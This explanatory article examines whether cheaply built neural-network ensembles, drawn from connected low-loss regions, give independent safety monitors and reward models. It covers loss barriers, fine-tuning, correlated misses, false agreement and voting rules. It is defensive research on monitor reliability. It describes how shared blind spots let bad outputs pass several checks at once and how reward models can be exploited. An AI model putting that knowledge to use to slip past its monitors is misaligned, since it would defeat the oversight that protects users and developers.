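# Whether ensembles along connected low-loss regions give genuinely independent safety checks

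## What are connected low-loss regions, and how are ensembles drawn from them?

An ensemble is a group of trained neural networks that all receive the same input. A user combines their outputs into one answer, usually by averaging or by a vote. Engineers have built ensembles for more than thirty years because a group tends to make fewer mistakes than its individual members do. Training many networks takes many times as much computation as training one, but since 2017 researchers have worked out several ways to get a whole ensemble with little more computation than a single network needs. These methods rely on the fact that one can often start from a good network, change its internal numbers a great deal in the right direction, and pass only through other good networks on the way.

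AI developers now use models to check other models. Several checks are better than one if they fail on different inputs, but otherwise the extra checks add cost and a false sense of safety. The members of an ensemble that takes little compute to build have a lot in common, and only experiments can show how often these similarities lead to shared mistakes.

### Networks, training and checks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. ResNet-20, a small image classifier that researchers often use in experiments, has about 270,000 parameters, and large language models have billions. A complete setting of the parameters, written θ, is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The loss L(θ) measures how badly the network with that setting performs on a body of data, so lower is better. We can picture the loss as the height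 of the ground in a landscape where each place is a possible network.

A training run usually starts at a random point in this landscape and moves downhill. At each step, the computer runs the network on a small batch of examples and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. The learning rate sets the size of the shifts, and one pass through all the examples is an epoch. The starting values, the order of the examples and the cropping or flipping of images are chosen at random. A random seed is a number that fixes these random choices, so two runs with different seeds take different routes even when everything else is equal. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one point in a run.

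Language models are usually trained in two stages. Pretraining on a vast body of text takes most of the money and computing time. Fine-tuning then continues from the pretrained parameters with a much smaller set of examples, to fit the model for a particular job. A model can be fine-tuned as a monitor, which checks an AI system's outputs or actions and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It can also be fine-tuned as a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score an AI system's answers; developers then train the system to earn high scores. A blind spot in a monitor lets bad outputs through, but one in a reward model can do more damage because training for high scores pushes the system towards it.

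How much to trust such a check depends partly on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it answers with 90% confidence. Trust also depends on distribution shift, a difference between the training inputs and the inputs a model receives in use. Distribution shift is to be expected in monitoring, because the misbehaviour that matters most may be of a kind nobody had examples of beforehand.

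Suppose three monitors each miss one bad output in ten. All three would miss the same bad output one time in a thousand if they fail independently, but one time in ten if they have identical blind spots. The hope is to get close to one in a thousand with roughly the training needed for one monitor. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017) subtitled *Snapshot Ensembles* "Train 1, get M for free", but they were aiming for accuracy on image benchmarks, and an ensemble can lower average error without its members failing independently.

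### The straight line and the loss barrier

Take two trained networks, A and B, with the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers and connections. Their parameters match up one to one, so it is possible to blend them: multiply each of A's parameters by 1 − λ, multiply B's by λ, and add. At λ = 0 the blend is A, at λ = 1 it is B, and in between it moves along the straight line from one to the other. The loss barrier is the height of the worst point on that line above the average height of the two ends. In the form that Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, gives:

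B = max over λ in [0, 1] of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

For example, suppose a toy network has two parameters, u and v, and multiplies its input by u and then by v. Its task is to return the input unchanged, which requires uv = 1, and its loss is (uv − 1)². Network A (u = 2, v = 0.5) and network B (u = 0.5, v = 2) both have zero loss. Halfway between them, u and v are both 1.25, so their product is 1.5625 and the loss is about 0.316. This is the highest loss on the straight line between A and B, so the barrier is also about 0.316.

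Networks A and B in the toy example compute the same function, since each returns its input, yet the straight line between them crosses a loss barrier. A barrier is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that two networks behave differently. The curve v = 1/u also connects A to B, and the loss stays at zero along it.

Papers differ slightly in how they compute the barrier. *BUMP* (2026) uses the formula above and adds an accuracy barrier, calculated the same way from the lowest accuracy on the line. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) subtracts an average of the two end losses weighted by λ. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) subtracts the higher end loss. If the ends have losses of 0.20 and 0.24 and the line peaks at 0.30, the barrier is 0.08 by Crisostomi's formula and 0.06 by Song and Zheng's. All versions agree when the two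 networks have equal loss, and most barriers in the literature are so small or so large that the choice of formula hardly matters.

Two networks have linear mode connectivity when the barrier between them is close to zero. "Mode" is an older word for a separate low point in the landscape. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, test for it by measuring classification error at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the networks, and treat a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier. A basin is a low-loss region in which loss also stays low along the straight lines between trained models. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, define a basin more precisely as a convex set of parameter settings, which means it contains the whole straight line between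 any two of its points. Inside the basin, the loss stays, on average, within a small amount ε of its mean, and a short random step beyond the edge raises the loss by at least 2ε on average.

### Curved paths

Networks on the straight line between the weights of two separately trained networks usually perform badly. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts and tested networks along the line between them. One pair used the VGG-16 architecture and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each trained network misclassified about 7% of the test images, while the network at the middle of the line misclassified 90%, the same as random guessing.

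They then looked for a way round, and the method is simple. Freeze the two trained networks, w₁ and w₂, as the ends of a path. Put a third setting θ, the bend, at the midpoint between them, and let the path run straight from w₁ to θ and straight from θ to w₂:

φ(t) = 2[(0.5 − t)w₁ + tθ] for t up to 0.5

φ(t) = 2[(1 − t)θ + (t − 0.5)w₂] for t from 0.5 to 1

Training minimises the average of L(φ(t)) over all t between 0 and 1. Each step draws a random t, builds the network at that point on the path, and computes the gradient of its loss on a batch of examples. The step then moves only the bend, in proportion to the bend's share in the sampled network, so samples near the ends of the path have almost no effect. After many steps, the bend settles where both halves of the path have low loss. An epoch takes less than 1.5 times as long as an epoch of ordinary training. In the toy network, placing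 the bend at u = v = 1 lowers the highest loss on the path from 0.316 to 0.016.

For VGG-16, error along the bent path never exceeded 7.3%. For ResNet-164, a deeper network, on the harder 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, error reached 98.8% along the straight line and 26.1% along the bent path, compared with 24.4% at the endpoints. Garipov and colleagues found the same pattern with a smooth curve instead of a bend, and with a small recurrent network that predicts text. The paths are not unique: two searches between the same endpoints, which were 50 units apart, found paths whose bends were nearly 30 units apart. Felix Draxler and colleagues independently found such paths in the same year.

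Networks along a path make different predictions, unlike those in the toy example, which all compute the same function. Garipov and colleagues tested this by pairing one end of a path with points further and further along it. From about 40% of the way, the pair had as low an error as an ensemble of the two separately trained ends. They also averaged the predictions of 50 networks spaced evenly along one path. That ensemble had an error of 21.03%, compared with 22.0% for the two ends alone and 21.01% for three separately trained networks. The 50 networks were thus about as accurate as three separately trained ones, and three parameter settings, two ends and a bend, also define the path.

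Connection by a curved path is a poor test of independence. Kwok and colleagues note theoretical and experimental evidence that most or all good solutions may be joined by low-loss curves, and they leave curved paths aside partly for that reason. Neyshabur and colleagues likewise require straight lines "to avoid trivial connectivity results". If most or all good solutions are joined by curves, then even networks trained separately from different random starts lie in one connected low-loss region, and curved connection can't distinguish an ensemble that takes little compute to build from one that takes a lot. Straight-line connection distinguishes them fairly well. In this stricter sense, a connected ensemble is one whose members all lie in a single basin.

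### Several members from one training run

Huang and colleagues build a snapshot ensemble from a single training run by dividing it into cycles, so that the network settles several times rather than once, as in ordinary training. Each cycle starts with a high learning rate, which pushes the network out of wherever it had settled, and then lowers the rate along half a cosine wave almost to zero, so that the network settles again. They save a checkpoint at the end of each cycle. A 300-epoch run with 50-epoch cycles gives six snapshots, and at test time the user averages the predicted probabilities of the last few. With a 100-layer network on CIFAR-100, this cut the error from 19.25% to 17.41% without extra training compute. In a comparison on a smaller network, a snapshot ensemble did about as well as two separately trained networks.

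All snapshots share a starting point, data and architecture, and each inherits the training history of its predecessors. Even so, they may lie in different basins. Huang and colleagues drew straight lines from the last snapshot to each earlier one and found error spikes on most of them. When they saved checkpoints from an ordinary run without restarts, the last two lay in the same basin as the final model, and their outputs correlated strongly with its outputs. The high learning rate at each restart seems to separate the snapshots, and ensembles with a higher restart rate usually had lower error. Huang and colleagues offered the line plots as a qualitative check, and the plots cover only one architecture, but they are reason enough not to assume that a snapshot ensemble is connected.

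Fast geometric ensembling, which Garipov and colleagues built on their curve-finding results, is designed to stay in low-loss regions. After ordinary training for about 80% of the usual time, the learning rate rises and falls in short, shallow cycles of two to four epochs, and the user saves a checkpoint each time the rate reaches its lowest value. Low-loss directions exist around any good network, so the method doesn't search for a path. On ResNet-164, consecutive checkpoints were about 7 units apart, compared with about 40 for snapshot ensembling, and the straight segments between them had lower loss than the checkpoints. One run yields between 6 and 22 networks. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, five extra epochs from a pretrained network lowered error from 23.87% to 23.31%.

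The members share nearly all their training, so their predictions are more alike than those of separately trained networks. Garipov and colleagues report that two networks from one fast geometric ensembling run gave different answers on 14.57% of CIFAR-100 test images, compared with 19.97% for two separately trained networks. Their ensembles were still often more accurate than ensembles of separately trained networks, because the method produces many more networks for the same amount of training.

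A third recipe, SWAG, does away with saved members altogether and generates new ones on demand. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, start from a trained network and continue with a fairly high, constant learning rate, so that the parameters wander around the low ground without settling. Along the way the computer keeps a running average of the parameters, θ_SWA, and a running average of their squares, which together give the spread Σ of each parameter. It also stores the last K deviations from the average as the columns of a matrix D. These quantities describe a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud around the average, and a new network is one random draw from it:

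θ_new = θ_SWA + (1/√2) Σ^½ z₁ + (1/√(2(K − 1))) D z₂

Here z₁ and z₂ are lists of random numbers from the standard normal distribution, z₁ with one entry per parameter and z₂ with K entries. The z₁ term perturbs each parameter separately, by an amount scaled to that parameter's spread. The z₂ term shifts all the parameters together along directions in which they varied during training. Recording the spreads and directions adds almost nothing to the training time, but it requires storing K extra vectors the size of the model. Drawing a new ensemble member requires no further training.

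SWAG members share more than those of any other ensemble here, because they all come from one complete run with one starting point and one data order. They differ only in where each is drawn around a single centre, and Maddox and colleagues describe the distribution they are drawn from as approximating the shape of one basin. Using θ_SWA alone, as a single merged model, is a separate technique with a different purpose. Crisostomi mentions an extension by Benton and colleagues, who draw members from many-sided low-loss shapes instead of curves.

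### Forked runs

According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), linear connectivity usually appears when two networks share an early stretch of training or when someone has first aligned their parameters, for example by reordering the neurons of one to match the other. Forked runs can test how much training two networks must share to end up in the same basin. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a forked-run experiment as starting two or more continuations from the same checkpoint, varying a single factor such as the data order or the random seed, and comparing the resulting models.

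Frankle and colleagues ran the experiment on standard image classifiers. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, finished training both with different data orders and augmentations, and measured the barrier between the results. With k = 0, the copies shared only their random starting values. For every network except a very small digit classifier, error in the middle of the line between the copies then rose to the level of random guessing, so sharing a random start was not enough to put two of these networks in one basin. The barrier shrank as k grew, and it vanished after 1.5% of training for VGG-16, 3% for ResNet-20, 16% for Inception-v3 and 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Later forks leave the copies less time to drift apart, which could have produced the effect by itself. They therefore repeated the test with two of the networks and gave each copy a full-length run after the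 fork. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original test.

Kwok and colleagues measured the same window more finely. They removed all other randomness, so that two copies of a network would stay identical unless disturbed, and then disturbed one copy once. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough for two ResNet-20 copies to end up with a large barrier between them. The same change made half a percent of the way through training had far less effect. By the middle of training, only a very large disturbance, a tenth of the network's initial scale, produced any barrier.

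*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reproduces the forking result on a deeper network, ResNet-110, and suggests why runs stay where they are even when low-loss paths lead elsewhere. The loss curves more sharply along parts of these paths, and training noise tends to keep a network out of those parts. If this explanation is right, a low-loss region may be connected but still act as a set of separate pockets during training. Copies forked late in a run therefore can't be relied on to spread out along the region.

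Forking one training run into several ensemble members saves little compute when the fork comes early, because the members share only the training before the fork. When ResNet-20 is forked at 3% of training, each member still needs the remaining 97% on its own, and the members still end up in one basin. Getting members into different basins requires forking even earlier, which takes practically as much compute as separate runs.

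### Fine-tuning one pretrained model several times

Pretraining a language model costs far more than fine-tuning it, so a developer can build an ensemble at little extra cost by fine-tuning one pretrained model several times with different seeds. The members of this finetune ensemble share their starting point, architecture, pretraining and usually their fine-tuning data. They differ in the order of the fine-tuning examples and in any new parameters the task requires. Finetune ensembles are the type most directly relevant to safety checks, because developers commonly make monitors and reward models by fine-tuning.

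Neyshabur and colleagues compared fine-tuning a pretrained model with training from scratch, using image classifiers on photographs, clip art, quick sketches and chest X-rays. They found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, but clear barriers between networks trained from scratch, even when both runs began from the same random values. The fine-tuned pairs also had fewer mistakes made by only one network. On clip art, the fine-tuned networks were 178 units apart in parameter space, while the networks trained from scratch were 822 units apart.

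Distance is part of the explanation. Song and Zheng quote a standard bound for two trained networks and their average:

L(θ_avg) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] ≤ (β/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where β limits how sharply the loss can curve. The square makes distance count heavily. With the clip-art figures, and the same β, the bound for the fine-tuned pair is about 21 times tighter. But the chest X-ray networks spoil the story somewhat: there the distances were 200 for the fine-tuned pair and 255 for the pair from scratch, much too close to account for a clean line in one case and a barrier in the other. Kwok and colleagues, too, found little or no relation between distance and barrier in fine-tuned language models. It seems to matter more that pretraining has already fixed what each part of the network does, so that corresponding parameters still correspond after fine-tuning.

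Two networks in the same low-loss basin can make different decisions even when accuracy barely drops along the straight line between them. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tested two fine-tuning seeds of one decision-making model, trained from the same released weights on the same rows of data. The accuracy barrier was 0.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.5. A second pair of seeds, with names in the data randomised, had no measurable barrier in overall accuracy. The first pair nevertheless disagreed on 8.3% of decisions. The network halfway between them disagreed with one on 4.2% and with the other on 4.7%, so behaviour shifted gradually along the line. Whether 8.3% is a lot depends on how often each model is wrong and on which inputs they disagree.

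Fine-tuned siblings do not always share a basin, and the exceptions also come from language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model for classifying text, from checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. Longer pretraining had made fine-tuning more stable in image models, but on two of the language tasks the longest-pretrained checkpoint gave the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in OLMo, a newer open model that generates text, when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. They disturbed training deliberately, sometimes by more than ordinary training noise would, so a typical fine-tuned ensemble may still sit in one basin, but a developer would have to measure the barriers to know.

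### Separately trained networks as the comparison

The standard baseline for all these recipes is the deep ensemble, a set of networks each trained separately and in full from a different random start. For language models, the nearest equivalent is a pretrain ensemble, whose members differ in both their pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, but few organisations can afford one at large scale. Straight lines in weight space between members of a deep ensemble normally cross a high loss barrier.

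| Ensemble | What all members share | What differs | Straight line between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Start, data, architecture, all training up to the earlier snapshot | Later training cycles | Often a barrier |
| Fast geometric | Start, data, architecture, about 80% of a run | A few epochs of short cycles | Low between neighbours |
| SWAG | One complete run | A random draw around its average | Low by design |
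| Forked run | Start, data, architecture, training before the fork | Data order and augmentation after the fork | Low if the fork comes late enough |
| Finetune | Pretraining, architecture, usually the fine-tuning data | Seed of fine-tuning | Usually low; exceptions in language models |
| Deep | Data, architecture | Random start, data order | High barrier |

Deep ensembles are only a relative standard of independence, because their members learn from the same examples, with the same wrong labels and gaps, and their shared architecture makes them more likely to find the same kinds of solution. Figures from Garipov and colleagues allow a rough check. Their separately trained ResNet-164 networks were each right on about 78.5% of test images. If their errors had been independent, exactly one network in a pair would have been right on about 34% of images, and the pair would have disagreed on at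 least that many. The networks actually disagreed on 20%. Networks from one fast geometric run, with nearly the same accuracy, disagreed on 14.6%, so most of the gap to independence remained even with separate training.

### Linear connectivity in large language models by 2026

Most of the classic experiments used image classifiers with at most tens of millions of parameters, but newer work extends them to language models. Song and Zheng treat shared pretraining as the most important reason that linear connectivity holds between models fine-tuned from a common ancestor. The widely used method of merging fine-tuned language models by averaging their parameters depends on this connectivity. Kwok and colleagues found instabilities in BERT and OLMo that qualify this account but do not refute it.

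*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) reports the largest tests on separately pretrained models. The tests used pairs of open models with the same architecture, mostly Pythia models, with one of each pair trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. Straight-line interpolation between the original weights failed at every size. At 6.9 billion parameters, the loss barrier was 3.74. Perplexity, the usual measure of text prediction, is the exponential of the loss, so it rose by a factor of about 42, from 13 at the ends of the line to 558 in the middle. The barrier was 8.10 for a pair of OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, and 7.50 for a pair of models with 1.8 billion parameters trained on different text collections from each other.

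Li and Shen then searched for ways to reorder both models' neurons and rotate their internal coordinates that would align the two models without changing either one's outputs. After this alignment, the barrier for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia pair fell to 0.18, equivalent to a rise in perplexity of about a fifth. It fell to 0.55 for the 1.8-billion pair and to 1.53 for OLMo, where perplexity at the middle of the line was still more than four times that at the ends. Li and Shen acknowledge that size alone does not explain the pattern.

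The low figures also make the blended models look better than they are. Li and Shen tuned the alignment on text from Wikipedia and measured the barrier on held-out text from the same source. A tenth of the way along the line between the 6.9-billion-parameter models, perplexity was 9.7, lower than at either end, which suggests that the alignment had partly fitted the blends to Wikipedia. On other tasks the blends did much worse than the original models. The original 1-billion-parameter Pythia model answered 84% of the questions in a science quiz correctly, compared with 64% for the aligned blend and 36% for the unaligned blend. On a second set of science questions, the original model scored 57% and the aligned blend 37%.

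Smaller experiments suggest that separately trained language models connect more readily along bent paths than along straight ones. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) used a bent path to connect GPT-2 models of 30 and 50 million parameters, where a straight line still crossed a barrier even after alignment. It also contains a proof that in narrow networks the set of perfect solutions can split into separate pieces, and that the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, can determine which piece a run reaches. Any path between two such pieces, even a curved one, must cross a barrier.

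## What would make two checks independent, and how is that measured?

A loss barrier is a property of two networks' parameters, but a developer who runs both networks as safety checks needs to know how often they make the same mistake. In principle, two networks could miss the same bad outputs or different ones, whether or not they share a basin. Some algebra makes the question precise and shows which parts of the answer require labelled examples.

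### Which mistakes count

A check can miss a bad output or raise a false alarm over a good one. Misses matter more for safety because the bad output may never be caught. But false alarms take up reviewers' time, and people start to ignore a check that raises too many.

Wrongly rejecting good outputs and missing bad ones need to be measured separately. Bad outputs are usually rare, so a check can have high overall accuracy and still miss most of them. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models, the newest from 2025, to judge feedback that other models had written on faulty computer programs from schools. Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time while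 missing three-quarters of the invalid feedback.

Let a check's error indicator E be 1 when it passes a bad output and 0 when it catches one. Its miss rate p is the share of bad outputs it passes. Two checks make independent errors if learning that one has missed a bad output doesn't change the other's chance of missing it. This definition applies however the checks were built and however different they look inside. Because it is relative to a particular stream of bad outputs, two checks can be close to independent on one test set and far from independent on another.

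### False agreement between two checks

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the name false agreement for the event that two models both accept the same false claim. Its rate, FA, is the average of E₁E₂, because that product is 1 only when both checks miss. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so here it equals FA − p₁p₂. An indicator that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), and the error correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Rearranging gives

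FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two checks each miss 5% of bad outputs. If their errors are independent, they jointly miss 0.25%. An error correlation of ρ = 0.4 adds 1.9 percentage points, which raises the joint rate to 2.15%, nearly nine times as high. Once the first check has missed a bad output, the second then misses it 43% of the time instead of 5%. Even a correlation of 0.05 would nearly double the joint misses, because the joint rate under independence is so small.

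False agreement (FA) can never exceed min(p₁, p₂), the miss rate of the better check. It reaches that limit when the other check also misses everything the better one misses. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, as Gorbett and colleagues point out, false agreement is 0.5% under independence and can be as high as 5%. The correlation ρ in that worst case is only 0.69, because two indicators with different averages can't match perfectly. A correlation of 0.69 may therefore mean that the weaker check catches nothing the better one misses, so Gorbett and colleagues also report ρ as a fraction of its maximum. They also compute a more direct figure, 1 − FA/min(p₁, p₂), which is the share of the better check's misses that the other check exposes by disagreeing. For the two checks that each miss 5%, this share is 95% under independence and 57% at ρ = 0.4.

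Two checks can do better than independence if each is strong where the other is weak, but the possible improvement is small when both are accurate. If each has a 5% miss rate, the correlation between their misses can't fall below about −0.05, and reaching that limit only lowers the rate at which both miss from 0.25% to zero.

Lowering the correlation between two checks does not help if it reduces accuracy too much. Suppose the developer replaces the second check with one whose correlation with the first is 0.2 instead of 0.4, but which misses 15% of bad outputs. False agreement rises slightly, from 2.15% to 2.3%.

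### Why separate training is not enough

Two networks don't necessarily fail independently just because neither influenced the other during training. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed this for redundant programs written by separate teams, and the same argument applies to trained networks.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine the whole population of versions that a development process could produce. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of that population that fails on x. Later work, such as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, calls this the difficulty of x. Now draw two versions at random. On a particular bad output x, both miss it with probability θ(x)², since the draws are independent. Averaging over all bad outputs gives

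FA = average of θ(x)² = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average miss rate. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if every bad output is equally hard. Separately produced checks therefore fail independently only in that special case, and otherwise they fail together more often than independence would predict.

Suppose one bad output in ten is hard to catch. Of all the checks a procedure could produce, 46.4% would miss a given hard output, and only 0.4% would miss a given one of the others. The average miss rate is then 5%, and the rate of false agreement, where two checks both miss a bad output, is 0.1 × 0.464² plus a negligible amount, or 2.15%. Shared difficulty alone produces the correlation of 0.4 from the earlier example, even though neither check influences the other. This is probably part of why the separately trained image classifiers that Garipov and colleagues compared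 disagreed much less often than they would have if their errors were independent.

Members of a connected ensemble share a stretch of training as well, and the same algebra shows what this adds. Let θₐ(x) be the share of checks descended from ancestor a that miss x, and let θ(x) now be its average over all the ancestors that might have been trained. For two checks with the same ancestor,

FA = p² + Var(θ) + average over x of Varₐ(θₐ(x))

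The new last term measures how much an input's difficulty depends on which ancestor the checks share. Two checks with separate ancestors don't have this term. Suppose that, for each hard output, 80% of the descendants miss it under half of the possible ancestors and 12.8% miss it under the other half. The average miss rate is still 46.4%, but false agreement between siblings rises from 2.15% to 3.28%. He and Yu (2026) give the general rule in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, for AI agents that vote on changes to computer systems. If a shared cause shifts both reviewers' failure rates, their failures are still correlated overall, even if they are independent for any fixed state of that cause.

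Since the extra term can't be negative, sharing an ancestor can't lower false agreement on average if the miss rate stays the same. The algebra doesn't give the size of the term. If the same inputs are hard for nearly all competent networks, the term is small and a finetune ensemble loses little compared with separate pretraining. These are averages over all the pairs a procedure could produce, and a particular pair may overlap much less.

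*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of research on redundant software, concludes that the assumption of independent failures is untenable. Engineers therefore have to assess how much dependence there is, which the review describes as hard. It also stresses that a program's reliability depends on its environment, because some inputs are more common in one environment than in another. The value of ρ depends on the environment for the same reason.

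### Counting more than two checks

With more than two checks, people often quote an effective number. Suppose J checks have errors with equal variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error contains J variance terms and J(J − 1) covariance terms, all divided by J², which comes to σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J. The average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

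n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, note that this is the continuous-score version of a correction from survey sampling. Five checks at ρ = 0.4 are equivalent to 5/2.6, or about 1.9, independent checks, and adding more at the same correlation can't raise the total above 1/ρ = 2.5. Panels of language models seem to do about as badly, based on Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

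The effective number describes the variance of an average, but it doesn't determine the chance that all the checks fail together, which is what matters when one objection is enough to stop a bad output. Eckhardt and Lee doubted in 1985 that a single correlation coefficient could capture how failures coincide, and *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives a short proof that it can't. Take three checks that are each wrong half the time. In one case, exactly two are wrong three-quarters of the time, and none is wrong otherwise. In another, exactly one is wrong three-quarters of the time, and all three are wrong otherwise. In both cases, any two checks are wrong together a quarter of the time, as they would be if they were independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero and the effective number is three. But all three are wrong together a quarter of the time in the second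 case and never in the first.

Failures of a whole group are most stubborn when they have a common cause. Suppose that something defeats every check at once with probability c, and that otherwise each check misses independently with probability a. The cause could be a wrong label that all the members learned from, or a kind of deception that their shared ancestor represents badly. In this model, which Chen uses too, the probability that all J checks miss is

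c + (1 − c)aᴶ

Adding checks shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change c. To match the running example, where each check misses 5% of bad outputs and ρ = 0.4, c must be 2.06% and a must be 3.0%. The table compares this model with the one in which a tenth of bad outputs are hard. Both models give the same miss rate for each check and the same pairwise correlations.

| Number of checks | Effective number at ρ = 0.4 | All miss: independent errors | All miss: a tenth of bad outputs hard | All miss: common cause |
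|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.25% | 2.15% | 2.15% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.013% | 1.00% | 2.06% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.00003% | 0.22% | 2.06% |
| 10 | 2.2 | about 10⁻¹¹% | 0.005% | 2.06% |

Treating five such checks as 1.9 independent ones implies that about 0.3% of bad outputs will get past all five. That estimate is roughly right if a tenth of the outputs are hard, but more than six times too low if the failures have a common cause. Comparing checks in pairs can't distinguish these two situations, so a developer has to count the cases in which every check fails.

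Chen did this for a large set of language models, and they all failed together about two and a half times as often as a standard statistical model fitted to pairs of them predicted. The statistical model assumes that each yes-or-no error occurs when a hidden, normally distributed score falls below a threshold, so it needs the correlation between the hidden scores. That was 0.78, while the correlation between the errors themselves was only 0.53. An earlier version of the analysis mistakenly used the lower number, which made the models appear to fail together 32 times as often as predicted.

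### Turning several verdicts into one

The way the developer combines the verdicts also affects how much dependence hurts. Under the strictest rule, a flag from any member raises the alarm, so a bad output gets through only if every member misses it. Under majority vote, it gets through if more than half miss it. Averaging works on scores instead of verdicts. If three monitors give an output suspicion scores of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.30 and the threshold is 0.5, the average of 0.52 raises an alarm, but a majority vote doesn't, because two of the three scores are below the threshold.

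The next table applies two of these rules to three checks that each miss 5% of bad outputs and raise false alarms on 5% of good ones. It assumes false alarms overlap the same way misses do.

| Rule | Independent errors | A tenth of inputs hard | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm if any of three objects | 0.01% missed, 14.3% false alarms | 1.0% missed, 9.5% false alarms | 2.1% missed, 10.6% false alarms |
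| Alarm if at least two object | 0.7% missed, 0.7% false alarms | 4.5% missed, 4.5% false alarms | 2.3% missed, 2.3% false alarms |

When a tenth of the inputs are hard, the majority vote misses 4.5% of bad outputs, barely better than one check alone. Nearly half of all possible checks miss each hard output, so two out of three often do. When more than half of the checks get an input wrong, adding votes makes the wrong verdict more likely. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports an example with repeated calls to one model. On the fifth of items that a single call usually got wrong, the share of correct verdicts fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% with seven and zero with nine. The zero was guaranteed because the same nine calls were used to select those items, but the binomial formula does predict a decline.

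Blocking an output whenever any member objects never misses more bad outputs than majority vote does. It raises more false alarms, but the more the members' false alarms are correlated, the more they overlap and the fewer good outputs are blocked in total. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) measured this tradeoff with three language-model judges that had to spot claims on which the evidence conflicts. Flagging a claim if any judge saw a conflict raised the share of such claims caught from 77.3% to 89.3%, but lowered accuracy on claims with clear evidence from 78% to 67%.

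A single check with a lower alarm threshold would also catch more and raise more false alarms, so a fair comparison holds the false-alarm rate fixed. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) does this for judgments of mathematical solutions by allowing each rule to reject at most 0%, 5% or 10% of correct solutions. A rule that exceeds the limit counts as rejecting nothing.

Rules between the two extremes can work better than either. Jain and colleagues tested 14 judges, and a majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four objections were enough, the panel caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. They chose the threshold of four using human labels, which may make the result look better than it would on new data. The judges also tended to catch the same items. If each had independently caught a quarter of the invalid feedback, a majority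 vote would have caught only about 4% of it, rather than 19.2%. Even the four-objection rule missed more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback, because fewer than four judges objected to it.

Adding reviewers gives no extra protection against shared faults if the number of required approvals stays fixed. He and Yu prove in their setting that adding reviewers can't raise the smallest number of faults that could reach enough reviewers to authorise an action. If three approvals are enough and one fault could mislead three reviewers, it could still mislead those three after the panel grows.

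The rule also determines how much one truly different check helps. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) replaced one of seven language-model judges of computer code with the result of a few tests run on the code. The panel's effective number did not measurably change, but its accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.6% when the test result replaced a vote on the majority side. The whole gain came from cases in which the judges had split four to three, since one vote can't overturn a wider majority. Almost two-thirds of the panel's errors had wider majorities, so the test result could not correct them. If one objection had been enough to reject the code, a failed test would have stopped it no matter how many judges approved.

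When members give scores, taking the lowest one is the counterpart of letting any member object. Afrin and Shihab compared this rule with plain averaging and four other rules, using five reward models to pick answers to school mathematics problems. Taking the lowest score led to a correct answer on 10.8% of the 120 problems, compared with 10.0% for averaging, a difference well within chance. None of the other rules clearly beat averaging either.

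### What disagreement can and cannot reveal

Developers can measure disagreement between members without labels, which makes it a popular stand-in for independence. On bad outputs, two checks disagree at a rate of p₁ + p₂ − 2FA, where p₁ and p₂ are their miss rates and FA is the rate at which both miss. Two checks that each miss 5%, with a correlation of ρ = 0.4 between their misses, disagree on 5.7% of bad outputs, as do two uncorrelated checks that each miss 2.94%. The first pair jointly misses 2.15% and the second 0.09%, so pairs with the same disagreement rate can differ 25-fold in false agreement.

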